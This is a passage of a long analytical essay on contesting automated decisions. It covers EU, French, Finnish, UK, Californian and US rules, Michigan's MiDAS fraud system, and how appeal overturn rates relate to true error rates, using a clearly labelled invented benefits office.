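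The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and, if the person asks, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. If the explanation would reveal a protected secret, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to seek administrative review, and the authority may not base its answer only on the algorithm. A court can then examine the decision and may require the authority to disclose how the algorithm works. The authority may not fully automate decisions that use sensitive data.

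The Council also required the authority to understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. It therefore concluded that a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The French rule thus places a legal limit on the use of models that nobody can explain, which were a difficulty for Huq's argument in the previous section.

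France is slightly more permissive than Finland about the review. A French official may take the algorithm's output into account, provided it is not the only basis for the new decision. Whether the review is then independent enough of the first result depends on how officials apply the rule.

### Complaints, suspensions and opt-outs

Online platforms make far too many decisions about posts and accounts for the French or Finnish approach to be practical. The EU's Digital Services Act instead sets rules for complaints. Under Article 20, people can complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform removes their content, suspends their account or decides to leave up something they reported. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

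Supervision is a weaker requirement than review, so a platform could argue that software may propose an answer to each complaint while trained staff oversee the process. However, the ban on purely automated answers suggests that a person must have some part in each result. Small platforms are generally exempt. A user who loses the complaint can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a person to make some decisions about workers but only to review others. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and taxi services. Under Article 10(5), a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally harmful. For other decisions, including a refusal to pay for a completed job, Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation and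 a review. The platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if correction is impossible, pay compensation.

This division reflects how much harm a wrong decision can do before someone corrects it. A driver whose account is blocked cannot earn from it while she waits for an answer, whereas a platform can usually pay a missing fare later. EU law on airline passenger data similarly requires a person to check every automated match before the authorities act on it. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. After that, automated suspensions like those in the Dutch case against Uber would be unlawful even if a person reviewed them afterwards.

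The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 regulations let consumers opt out when a business uses automated technology for a significant decision about, for example, lending, housing, employment or healthcare. But a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

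The regulations let a business offer a human appeal instead of the right to opt out. This is a considerable change for the consumer, who can then contest the automated decision but not prevent it. A business that expects few appeals has a reason to prefer them to opt-outs. The regulations do not bind public agencies, so they would not cover an office like the invented office.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

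The EU's AI Act could demand more of people while a system is in use. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone is entitled to public benefits, so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be aware of automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. But the article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

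Amendments to the law have postponed these duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of the amendments in June 2026, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates their adoption to 29 June. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to benefit systems. Until then, a claimant in the EU has to rely mainly on Article 22 and the national law that authorises the automation.

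### The gap after the review

Suppose an employer's software rejects a job application. The applicant asks for human intervention, and a recruiter reads the application carefully and rejects it again. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2018) pointed out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the second rejection may no longer count as solely automated, because a person took part in it. The safeguards in Article 22 may then not cover it, and the applicant's request for human intervention would have used up her right to contest the outcome.

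The applicant could reply that the decision is still the original automated one because the recruiter only confirmed it. That is plausible if the recruiter adopted the software's reasons, but less so if the recruiter found a new reason, perhaps a gap in her employment history that the software had ignored. She would then have had no chance to respond to the reason she is now being rejected. The UK's new articles leave the same problem, because they too apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement.

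A careless review may leave the applicant with more rights than a careful one. If the recruiter merely clicked "confirm", the second decision still lacks meaningful human involvement and the safeguards continue to apply. Courts and regulators do check whether a review was more than a formality. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the judges dismissed Uber's human reviews as a symbolic act. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* says the ICO's report similarly warns that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules. But the applicant would have to show that the review was a formality, and the employer holds the evidence.

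The gap matters less where another law provides a right of appeal. A British benefit claimant can go to the tribunal after an unsuccessful reconsideration, whether or not a person made the second decision. The rejected job applicant usually has no general right of appeal. She can request her data, complain to the regulator or sue if she suspects discrimination, but none of these by itself reopens the decision.

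Legislators could close the gap by granting the right even when a person took part in the decision. The Platform Work Directive largely does this. Its right to an explanation and a review covers decisions that an automated system made or supported, so a company cannot avoid it by showing that an employee was involved.

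## Harm done before the review

A claimant who wins her review may receive the money three months after her rent was due. Premise 2 of the argument for later review is that the institution can undo the harm done in the meantime or compensate for it.

Some decisions are easy to reverse, such as a platform's refusal to pay for one completed job. An institution can reverse other decisions but not their consequences. A benefits office that pays arrears still cannot give a tenant back the flat she lost while she waited. Some decisions cannot be reversed at all. Once inspectors have destroyed a consignment of food, or a platform has hidden a post about a demonstration until after the demonstration is over, a successful complaint can bring only an apology or compensation.

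The same decision can belong to different groups for different people. A claimant with savings can get by after a wrong refusal that would cause another claimant to lose her home. The invented benefits office already checks savings, so it has some of the information it needs to tell these claimants apart.

### Three months without the money

Suppose the invented office's benefit is £600 a month and a review takes three months. The 420 claimants who win will each have gone without £1,800 by then, a total of £756,000.

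The office pays all of this back. If it also paid interest at 8% a year, and each month's benefit was due at the start of the month, it would owe each claimant another £24, or about £10,000 in total. Interest at that rate compensates someone who could have borrowed at 8%, which a person with no savings and no income probably could not. In the office's accounts, the delay costs almost nothing to put right, because they leave out any late fees, expensive loans or evictions it caused.

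### When a hearing may come after the decision

American courts have argued for decades about whether the government may stop paying a benefit before holding a hearing. The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", and the courts treat a benefit as property if the law entitles the recipient to it. The government must therefore offer some kind of hearing before the loss becomes final.

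The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned a fairly careful procedure for ending welfare payments in New York City. A caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should end. The recipient then had seven days to request a review by a more senior official and could submit a written statement. If she lost, payments stopped at once. She could still have a full hearing before an independent state officer, and if she won, she would receive everything the city had withheld.

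The Court held this was not enough, because the recipient could not speak to the deciding official or question witnesses before the payments ended. Stopping welfare during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It would also make the dispute harder to win, since someone trying to find food and rent money has little time to fight a bureaucracy. State rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but officials admitted they did not keep to those limits.

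The Court accepted that the city would probably never recover money paid to ineligible people in the meantime, and suggested prompt hearings to reduce the cost. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that a government that could not stop payments quickly would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. This is a serious objection, because an applicant who waits months for a first payment may be just as poor as a recipient whose payments stop.

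Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded, from medical reports, that he had recovered. He could have a hearing only after the payments ended. The Court upheld the procedure and set out three factors for deciding such cases:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
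3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court considered Eldridge's interest weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Written medical reports settled most disability cases, so an oral hearing would add less than in cases where officials had to judge whether someone was telling the truth. The Court also expected that most recipients would ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until it was held.

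The Court's treatment of the harm is less convincing. To explain why it could hear the case before Eldridge had used the agency's own reviews, it accepted that he had at least an arguable claim that back payments could not repair his loss. Later it conceded that a wait of more than a year could cause significant hardship, but pointed to food stamps and other public assistance. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that, reportedly, the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

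US law also has exceptions for emergencies and accidents. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court recognised that officials may act first where the public is in danger, and cited the seizure of food unfit to eat. Under *Parratt v. Taylor*, a remedy after the event can be enough if the loss came from a random and unauthorised act, since the state could hardly have held a hearing beforehand. According to Justia's summary of *Daily Services, LLC v. Valentino* (2014), officials in Ohio had filed judgments and liens for more than $54 million against a company without hearing it first. A federal appeals court applied *Parratt* and ruled for the officials.

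*Parratt* would rarely help an institution that automates its decisions, because it does not apply to losses caused by an established state procedure. It is hard to argue that software that applies the same rules to thousands of people is not such a procedure.

### Applying the three factors to the invented office

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* both concerned people who were already receiving a benefit. The invented office refuses new claims, so an American court might not give its claimants the same protection. The three factors are still useful for organising the problem.

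The first factor depends on who claims the benefit. If most claimants have no other income, they resemble the families in *Goldberg*, and three months is a long time to wait. For the second factor, 15% of the office's refusals are wrong, but a hearing would help more with a question of judgement, such as the missed appointment, than with a savings limit.

The third factor counts against a full hearing before every refusal. The office would need 60,000 hours a year for hearings of three hours each, compared with 4,350 for review on request.

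Eldridge had safeguards other than a hearing before his payments stopped. The agency had told him its tentative conclusion and its reasons, offered his representative access to the file and invited a written reply. The late hearing approved in *Mathews* was thus for someone who had already had a chance to answer. The ruling gives much less support to an office that first contacts a claimant to refuse the claim.

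Before refusing a claim, the invented office could send the claimant a draft refusal that states the savings figure it relied on, and allow two weeks for corrections. If 1,450 people replied each year and each reply took an hour to read, staff would spend 1,450 hours a year reading them. Everyone who received a draft would also wait another two weeks for an answer.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, shows what can happen when the chance to answer exists mainly in theory. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the system in October 2013, at a cost of $52 million (Bridge Michigan, 2024). Unemployment in the state had earlier peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024).

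The most detailed account of how MiDAS worked is in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. At that stage the court had to take the claimants' allegations as true. MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with records from employers and government bodies, going back as far as six years before its launch. It flagged any discrepancy without checking whether the employer had made the mistake.

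MiDAS also spread income evenly over time. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other nine, MiDAS would average her earnings to $500 a week and treat her reports for those nine weeks as fraudulent. Australia's Robodebt scheme later relied on similar averaging.

MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to an online account that many people no longer had any reason to open. The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, with "I needed the money" among the possible answers. It did not explain why the claimant was under suspicion. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply within ten days.

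Claimants had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of four times its amount. They had 30 days to appeal, and a person reviewed the case only if they did. The complaint alleged that most people learned of the finding after the 30 days, some when the government took their tax refund. Patti Cahoo found out when the agency rejected a new claim for benefits, and she later lost her home because she could not pay the rent. Another claimant filed for bankruptcy.

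Objecting in time did not always prevent the harm. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline. The agency passed the case to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still unanswered, the agency took his tax refund. In September it finally read what he had submitted, declared its findings void and returned the money.

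Bauserman was one of many people waiting. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports a state audit's finding that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. People sometimes took time off work for a hearing, only for the case to be over as soon as they arrived.

The agency did not need to collect so quickly in these cases. Bauserman's benefits had ended in March 2014, so the fund was no longer paying him while his protest was pending. Suspending collection until someone read the protest would have risked a late repayment at most.

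### How often MiDAS was wrong

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that a later review of 22,427 cases found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from that review.

The figure applies to cases that the software handled alone. Staff had some part in another 28,000 or so, and Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 44% of those it had reviewed by May of that year. The full review ended in August. It covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, and the agency overturned nearly 70% of them, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

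Even the lower figure is very bad for an accusation of fraud. Some of the people the agency cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

### What the courts and the settlement repaired

The state argued that claimants did not need a lawsuit because they could appeal to the agency. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in July 2022, by four votes to three. It held that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. The appeals were not an adequate remedy because the claimants were challenging the use of MiDAS to take property without a fair process, rather than the calculation of their benefits. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages.

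The ruling allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. It is still directly relevant to premise 2, because Bauserman already had his money back and the majority evidently did not think the refund had settled his claim.

The federal case ended less well for the claimants. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let them sue agency officials, on the basis that the agency had stopped benefits and taken money without a proper hearing first. By the time the same court decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* in 2023, only four claimants remained, and the evidence about them looked different. None had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent each of them notices with a right of appeal months or years before it took their money or denied them new benefits. The court held that no clearly established law forbade this and granted two supervisors immunity. It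 did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutionally adequate, and the appeal no longer concerned whether the claimants had received them.

Compensation took much longer than the refunds. The agency was returning more than $20.8 million by August 2017, according to its announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle Bauserman's case. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the court's final approval in January 2024. The claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, say in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people will share the settlement. The average share is therefore less than $6,700 before legal fees.

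The agency itself put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Not all of them had lost money, and some who had were excluded from the settlement. It covered only people from whom the agency first collected on or after 9 March 2015, according to The Michigan Star's *Michigan Court Approves $20 Million Unemployment Fraud Settlement* (2023). The date seems to come from a six-month limit on bringing claims. Attorney General Dana Nessel acknowledged in her department's announcement of the court's preliminary approval (2023) that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced".

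### Trades that exchanges could cancel

Stock exchanges have reversed automated transactions much more successfully. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the worst of the crash. This removed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to the joint report that the two federal market regulators published that September.

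The exchanges could cancel the trades because their members had agreed in advance to rules that allowed the cancellation of "clearly erroneous" trades. The exchanges also had an exact record of every price and time, so nobody needed to judge an individual trader's circumstances. Shares took three business days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel most trades before any money or shares moved.

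An investor whose automatic order sold her shares at half their earlier price had to accept the loss, because a 50% fall was below the 60% threshold for cancelling trades. A trader who bought at one cent and quickly resold at a normal price could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and would then have to buy the shares again to deliver them. The exchanges chose the threshold only after the crash, so nobody trading that afternoon could know which trades would be cancelled. Regulators approved more specific thresholds later that year.

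Michigan also had exact records and could return every dollar it had seized. But claimants had gone months or years without that money, and repayment could not undo what happened to them during that time.

### What each remedy would cost

When a decision takes something away, the obvious remedy is to suspend it until the review. For a penalty or an old debt, as in Bauserman's case, suspension does little more than delay collection. Suspending a decision to end a benefit is more expensive, because the office has to keep paying.

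The invented office refuses new claims, so it has no payments to continue during a review. The equivalent would be to make provisional payments to everyone who asks for a review. The cost depends on how long the review takes.

| Length of review (invented office) | Withheld from the 420 who win, without provisional payments | Provisional payments to all 1,450 | Part paid to the 850 rightly refused |
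|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £756,000 | £2,610,000 | £1,530,000 |
| 2 months | £504,000 | £1,740,000 | £1,020,000 |
| 1 month | £252,000 | £870,000 | £510,000 |

These figures apply only if provisional payments would not encourage more people to request a review. The Supreme Court assumed in *Mathews* that they would. In the extreme case, all 20,000 refused claimants would request a review and the office would pay £36 million over three months, £30.6 million of it to people who did not qualify. The office could reduce the cost by limiting provisional payments to claimants with almost no savings, who are also the most likely to suffer lasting harm.

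Deadlines may be the cheapest remedy. At 1,450 requests a year, a three-month wait means about 360 cases are pending at any time. If those cases are only waiting their turn, the office could cut the wait to one month by clearing about 240 of them, a one-time effort of roughly 725 extra hours. After that, keeping up would take reviewers the same number of hours as before. The calculation fails if the three months are spent obtaining medical records, or if reviewers under pressure reject difficult cases to meet the deadline. As New York's missed time limits show, a deadline also needs some consequence, such as automatic provisional payment once it passes.

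A delay before the decision takes effect gives people time to object before they lose anything. If a benefit is already being paid, a one-month delay would cost £600 for each person whose payments were due to end, whether or not they objected. A delay does not help new claimants, who have no money coming in while they wait. It also fails if people do not know that the period has started, and many of the Michigan claimants say they did not know.

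Compensation costs the institution nothing until someone proves a loss, which makes it attractive to the institution and slow for the claimant. But it is the only remedy left when nobody can reverse the decision. If the invented office paid £5,000 to each of 20 claimants who lost their homes during the wait, it would spend £100,000, far less than provisional payments would cost. Some of those claimants might reasonably say that £5,000 was not enough.

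Michigan's later experience shows that paying claims before reviewing them and withholding payment until after review can both go badly. The agency paid out quickly during the pandemic, and in 2022 it waived $555 million in overpayments on 76,000 claims, or about $7,300 a claim, Metro Times reports. In December of that year, it had made no payments related to nearly 80% of some 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to an audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but anyone with an honest claim among them was waiting without money for the agency to establish that it was honest.

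Suspending a decision until it is reviewed is also a poor remedy when the harm would spread during the wait. If a bank releases a suspicious transfer while it investigates, a thief may have moved the money on before anyone reviews the case. If a platform restores a post containing a credible threat until a reviewer is free, the threatened person bears the risk. Acting first is reasonable in these cases, but the institution can often take a narrower action than its software allows. The bank can hold only the suspicious transfer, so that the customer can still pay her rent from the same account. The platform can hide the post without suspending the user, and keep a reviewer on duty at night to check it within hours.

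## Who asks for review, and what overturned decisions show

Deadlines and provisional payments help only claimants who have asked for a review, and in the invented benefits office, 2,400 of the 3,000 wrongly refused claimants never ask. Premise 3 of the argument for later review is that wrong decisions reach a reviewer. When reviews happen only on request, this depends on whether people ask for one after a refusal.

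### Five steps before a review

Before a reviewer opens the file, the affected person has to:

1. find out about the decision;
2. find out that software made it;
3. understand the reasons well enough to see what might be wrong;
4. believe that a review is worth the trouble;
5. ask for one before the deadline.

No single step has to be very difficult for most people to drop out. If 72.5% of the wrongly refused people who reached each step got past it, only 20% would get past all five, which is the share who ask for a review in the invented office.

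People do not always need to know that a decision was automated to challenge it. A British claimant can ask for a benefit refusal to be reconsidered without knowing whether a clerk or a computer made it, but she has to know that a computer made it to use the special rights that apply to automated decisions.

People flagged by Michigan's fraud system seem to have been stopped mainly at the first and last steps, since many allegedly learned of its findings too late to appeal. Someone whom software filters out without notice cannot take even the first step. Language may be an obstacle at the third step. A quarter of insured American adults told KFF, a health-policy research organisation, that they had difficulty with specific terms their insurer uses (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026).

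The ICO warns that an unclear explanation can also lead people to exercise their rights unnecessarily, so unclear letters may discourage some people with strong cases from asking for review while prompting others with weak cases to ask.

There is much less evidence about which groups drop out. Huq suspected that wealth, education and class predict appeals better than the merits of the case do. The largest datasets, on American health insurers and online platforms, cannot be used to test this because they count cases by company, not by the age, income or education of the people affected.

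### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare programme, which mainly covers people over 65. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval before it will pay for some treatments, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy. This approval, called prior authorisation, is itself the decision, not a prior review of one.

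Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least partly.

That makes about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 reversals, and 3.6 million refusals that nobody contested. If the uncontested refusals were wrong as often as the contested ones, insurers wrongly refused about 3.3 million requests. If all the uncontested refusals were right, insurers wrongly refused at most 380,000. That number could be lower because, as KFF points out, a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document the doctor later supplied.

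The newest figures, for 2025, come from reports that insurers had to publish by March 2026. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed. The 2024 figures covered all Medicare Advantage insurers and included urgent requests, so comparing the two years does not show that insurers became stricter or that appeals became less successful. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025, so an insurer that reports 0% of appeals approved may have rejected all of them or received none.

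Neither set of figures shows how many refusals software made. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require plans to report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI. Until insurers publish such data, the Medicare Advantage figures are evidence of how rarely people appeal, not of how often software is wrong.

There is little reason to think that people who don't appeal are satisfied. KFF's polling found that about two-thirds of people on Medicare consider insurers' delays and refusals a major problem. Appeals are rare even though a doctor can file one for the patient, which spares the patient some of the steps but gives the doctor's staff more work.

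### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

In the invented office, reviewers overturn 420 of the 1,450 refusals they review, an overturn rate of 29%. Only 15% of all the office's refusals are wrong, but the overturn rate is higher because wrongly refused claimants are four times as likely to ask for a review as rightly refused ones. Reviewers correct only 14% of all wrong refusals, which neither percentage shows.

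The overturn rate depends on the share of refusals that are wrong, how often wrongly refused people ask for review, how often rightly refused people ask, and the share of mistakes that reviewers recognise. The office can observe only the resulting rate. If reviewers again recognise 70% of the mistakes they see, offices that differ widely in the other three factors could have the same overturn rate.

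| Wrong refusals among 20,000 (invented) | Wrongly refused who ask | Rightly refused who ask | Requests | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (5%) | 60% | 4.5% | 1,450 | 420 |
| 3,000 (15%) | 20% | 5% | 1,450 | 420 |
| 10,000 (50%) | 6% | 8.5% | 1,450 | 420 |

An office where half of all refusals are wrong would therefore look no worse than one where a twentieth are wrong. The overturn rate can also change while the software stays the same. It would fall from 29% to 18% if 1,700 rightly refused claimants asked for a review instead of 850.

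Real appeals can be just as misleading. The government's own Medicare programme requires prior authorisation for only a few services, and KFF reports the results of first appeals for 2022. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Service (government Medicare, 2022) | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals overturned, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
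| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Equipment decisions had by far the highest overturn rate, but appeals overturned a much larger share of all ambulance refusals than of all equipment refusals. Perhaps only people with overwhelming cases appealed about equipment, or perhaps those refusals really were worse and most people gave up. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

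Successful appeals do give a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, shows that a platform must have made at least as many wrongful removals as it reversed on appeal, whoever chose to appeal. If few people complain, the true number may be far higher. For the invented office, the minimum is 420 wrong refusals, or 2.1%.

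The number of decisions reversed on appeal can be enough to show that a company broke its own promise. In the paper's hypothetical example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts, so its limit is 30,000 wrong removals, and it reverses 47,000 on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were themselves mistakes or acts of goodwill. This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of how many wrongly removed posts were never appealed.

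The rule applies only if the reversals concern the same group of decisions as the target and the reviewer applied the same standard to the same evidence. If a user wins by supplying new evidence, Agarwal and colleagues don't count the original removal as an error. That is a fair way to judge a platform's software, but it is less useful to a benefit claimant, who was entitled to the money whatever her file contained.

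A low number of reversals also doesn't show that a platform's software is accurate, even though a high number is evidence of mistakes. The software may be excellent, but users may also seldom appeal, or reviewers may seldom admit a mistake. Granting fewer appeals would make the platform's record look better even though fewer posts would be restored.

### Complaints to online platforms

Platforms and their critics both read more into reversals than the figures support. In a statement defending its moderation, TikTok (2026) said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025, and presented this as data on accuracy. That percentage is only a minimum for its error rate. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on a personal blog, Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides to a "self-graded error rate",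 and calculates it at 39.1% for the second half of 2025. But that rate covers only the decisions that people chose to contest.

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). After subtracting reversals that rested on new evidence or goodwill, this total gives a minimum for the number of wrong decisions.

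According to Maynard's figures, which come from the companies' official reports, TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, while YouTube did so in 9.6% of 7 million. YouTube's original decisions could be more accurate, or its reviewers could be stricter. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, so weak complaints may have lowered its reversal rate. The threat of suspension might also discourage some honest complaints.

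Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision, stating whether software made it. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million of these records with the reports that eight large platforms published for the same half-year. TikTok marked 91% of its recorded decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation but recorded almost all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers find implausible.

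For some platforms, these records separate automated decisions from human ones, but they do not separate the complaints in the same way. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for Snapchat's official report, lists one file for appeals and another for automated moderation. Neither the Commission's 30% nor Maynard's 39.1% separates reversals of automated decisions from reversals of human moderators' decisions.

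Combining TikTok's figures may give a misleading picture of its software's accuracy. TikTok reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 2.4% of the software's removals are wrong. About 7.1 million complaints succeeded, equal to 2.8% of the moderation actions TikTok reported taking on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. By Agarwal and colleagues' reasoning, the higher second percentage looks like evidence that the software is less accurate than TikTok claims.

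It isn't good evidence, because the two percentages describe different groups of decisions. Some complaints will have been about decisions by human moderators, decisions from before July, or posts that TikTok left up. The total number of actions is also uncertain. TikTok reported 259 million but sent the Commission records of only 169 million. With the smaller total, the 2.8% becomes 4.2%. Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies between the reports and the records at all eight platforms, and advise researchers to use both with caution.

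A platform could also avoid the comparison by choosing how to define accuracy. The DSA requires indicators of accuracy for automated moderation but, as Agarwal and colleagues note, doesn't define the term. If a platform defined it as the share of decisions not overturned after a complaint, complaint outcomes could never show that its reported accuracy was wrong.

According to the European Commission, the certified outside bodies that hear users' disputes overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes, a tiny and self-selected group. The result is some evidence that platforms uphold wrong decisions even after a complaint, but it reveals very little about ordinary moderation.

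### Mistakes in the applicant's favour

People rarely contest a decision that gives them what they asked for. If the invented office wrongly approved 2% of its 80,000 successful claims, it would pay 1,600 people who did not qualify. Some would not know about the mistake, and the others would have little reason to report it. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but nobody would notify them of individual payments.

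An office that judges its software by complaints will therefore notice wrongful refusals but miss wrongful approvals. If it made the software more lenient, complaints could fall and the software would appear to improve, even if wrongful approvals rose by more than wrongful refusals fell.

Content moderation is a partial exception because a post that stays up can harm someone who knows about it. *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, explains that users can ask an outside body to review a platform's decision to leave flagged content online. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. Courthouse News reports that the Centre found the large platforms repeatedly left up hateful content and also deleted legitimate posts.

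Complaints about removals don't cover the rule-breaking posts that automated moderation misses, and someone has to report those posts before they are reviewed. The European Commission's preliminary view in October 2025 was that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily burdensome to report illegal content, according to the American Society of International Law. The number of missed posts could be large. Facebook reports that its automated moderation has a recall of 52%, which by the usual definition means that it misses almost half of the content that breaks the rules.

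### Citizens as quality controllers

In *Imaginaries of better administration*, Esko and Koulu (2023) studied the statements that authorities and others submitted while the Finnish government was drafting its law on automated decisions. They identified four visions of digital administration, which they call understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible. They conclude that the debate mainly served the authorities' need to legitimise automation they were already using, and that the citizen's perspective was missing.

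The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes two researchers' concern that the drafters paid little attention to citizens, yet the finished system relies on them to complain when something goes wrong. Citizens become responsible for protecting their own rights and for keeping the whole system in order. The researchers ask how people can know when to complain if they don't understand how the authority reached its decision. They also suggest that people who trust computers to be objective may be slower to challenge a tax decision made by an algorithm.

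Koulu and Esko do not expect the problem to disappear as people who grew up with computers get older. A young claimant may find the online form easy to use without knowing how the authority behind it works or what she could object to.

The study examined documents about a law, so it doesn't measure how many Finns overlook a wrong decision, and the suggestion about trust remains a hypothesis. The criticism of the arrangement is still a good one, because an authority that receives no complaints can easily take their absence as a reason to stop looking for mistakes.

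The affected person often knows things the institution does not. Suppose the invented office refuses a claimant because an account in her name contains too much money. She may be able to show that the money belongs to her disabled brother and that she only manages it for him. An official who reread the same file would find nothing wrong. The ICO says people must have the chance to supply information the organisation may have missed.

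This is a good reason to ask claimants for their side of the story, but not to rely on them to check the software. The claimant knows whose money is in the account, but she cannot know whether the office has made the same mistake about 300 other carers, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to find out.

### Finding the mistakes nobody contests

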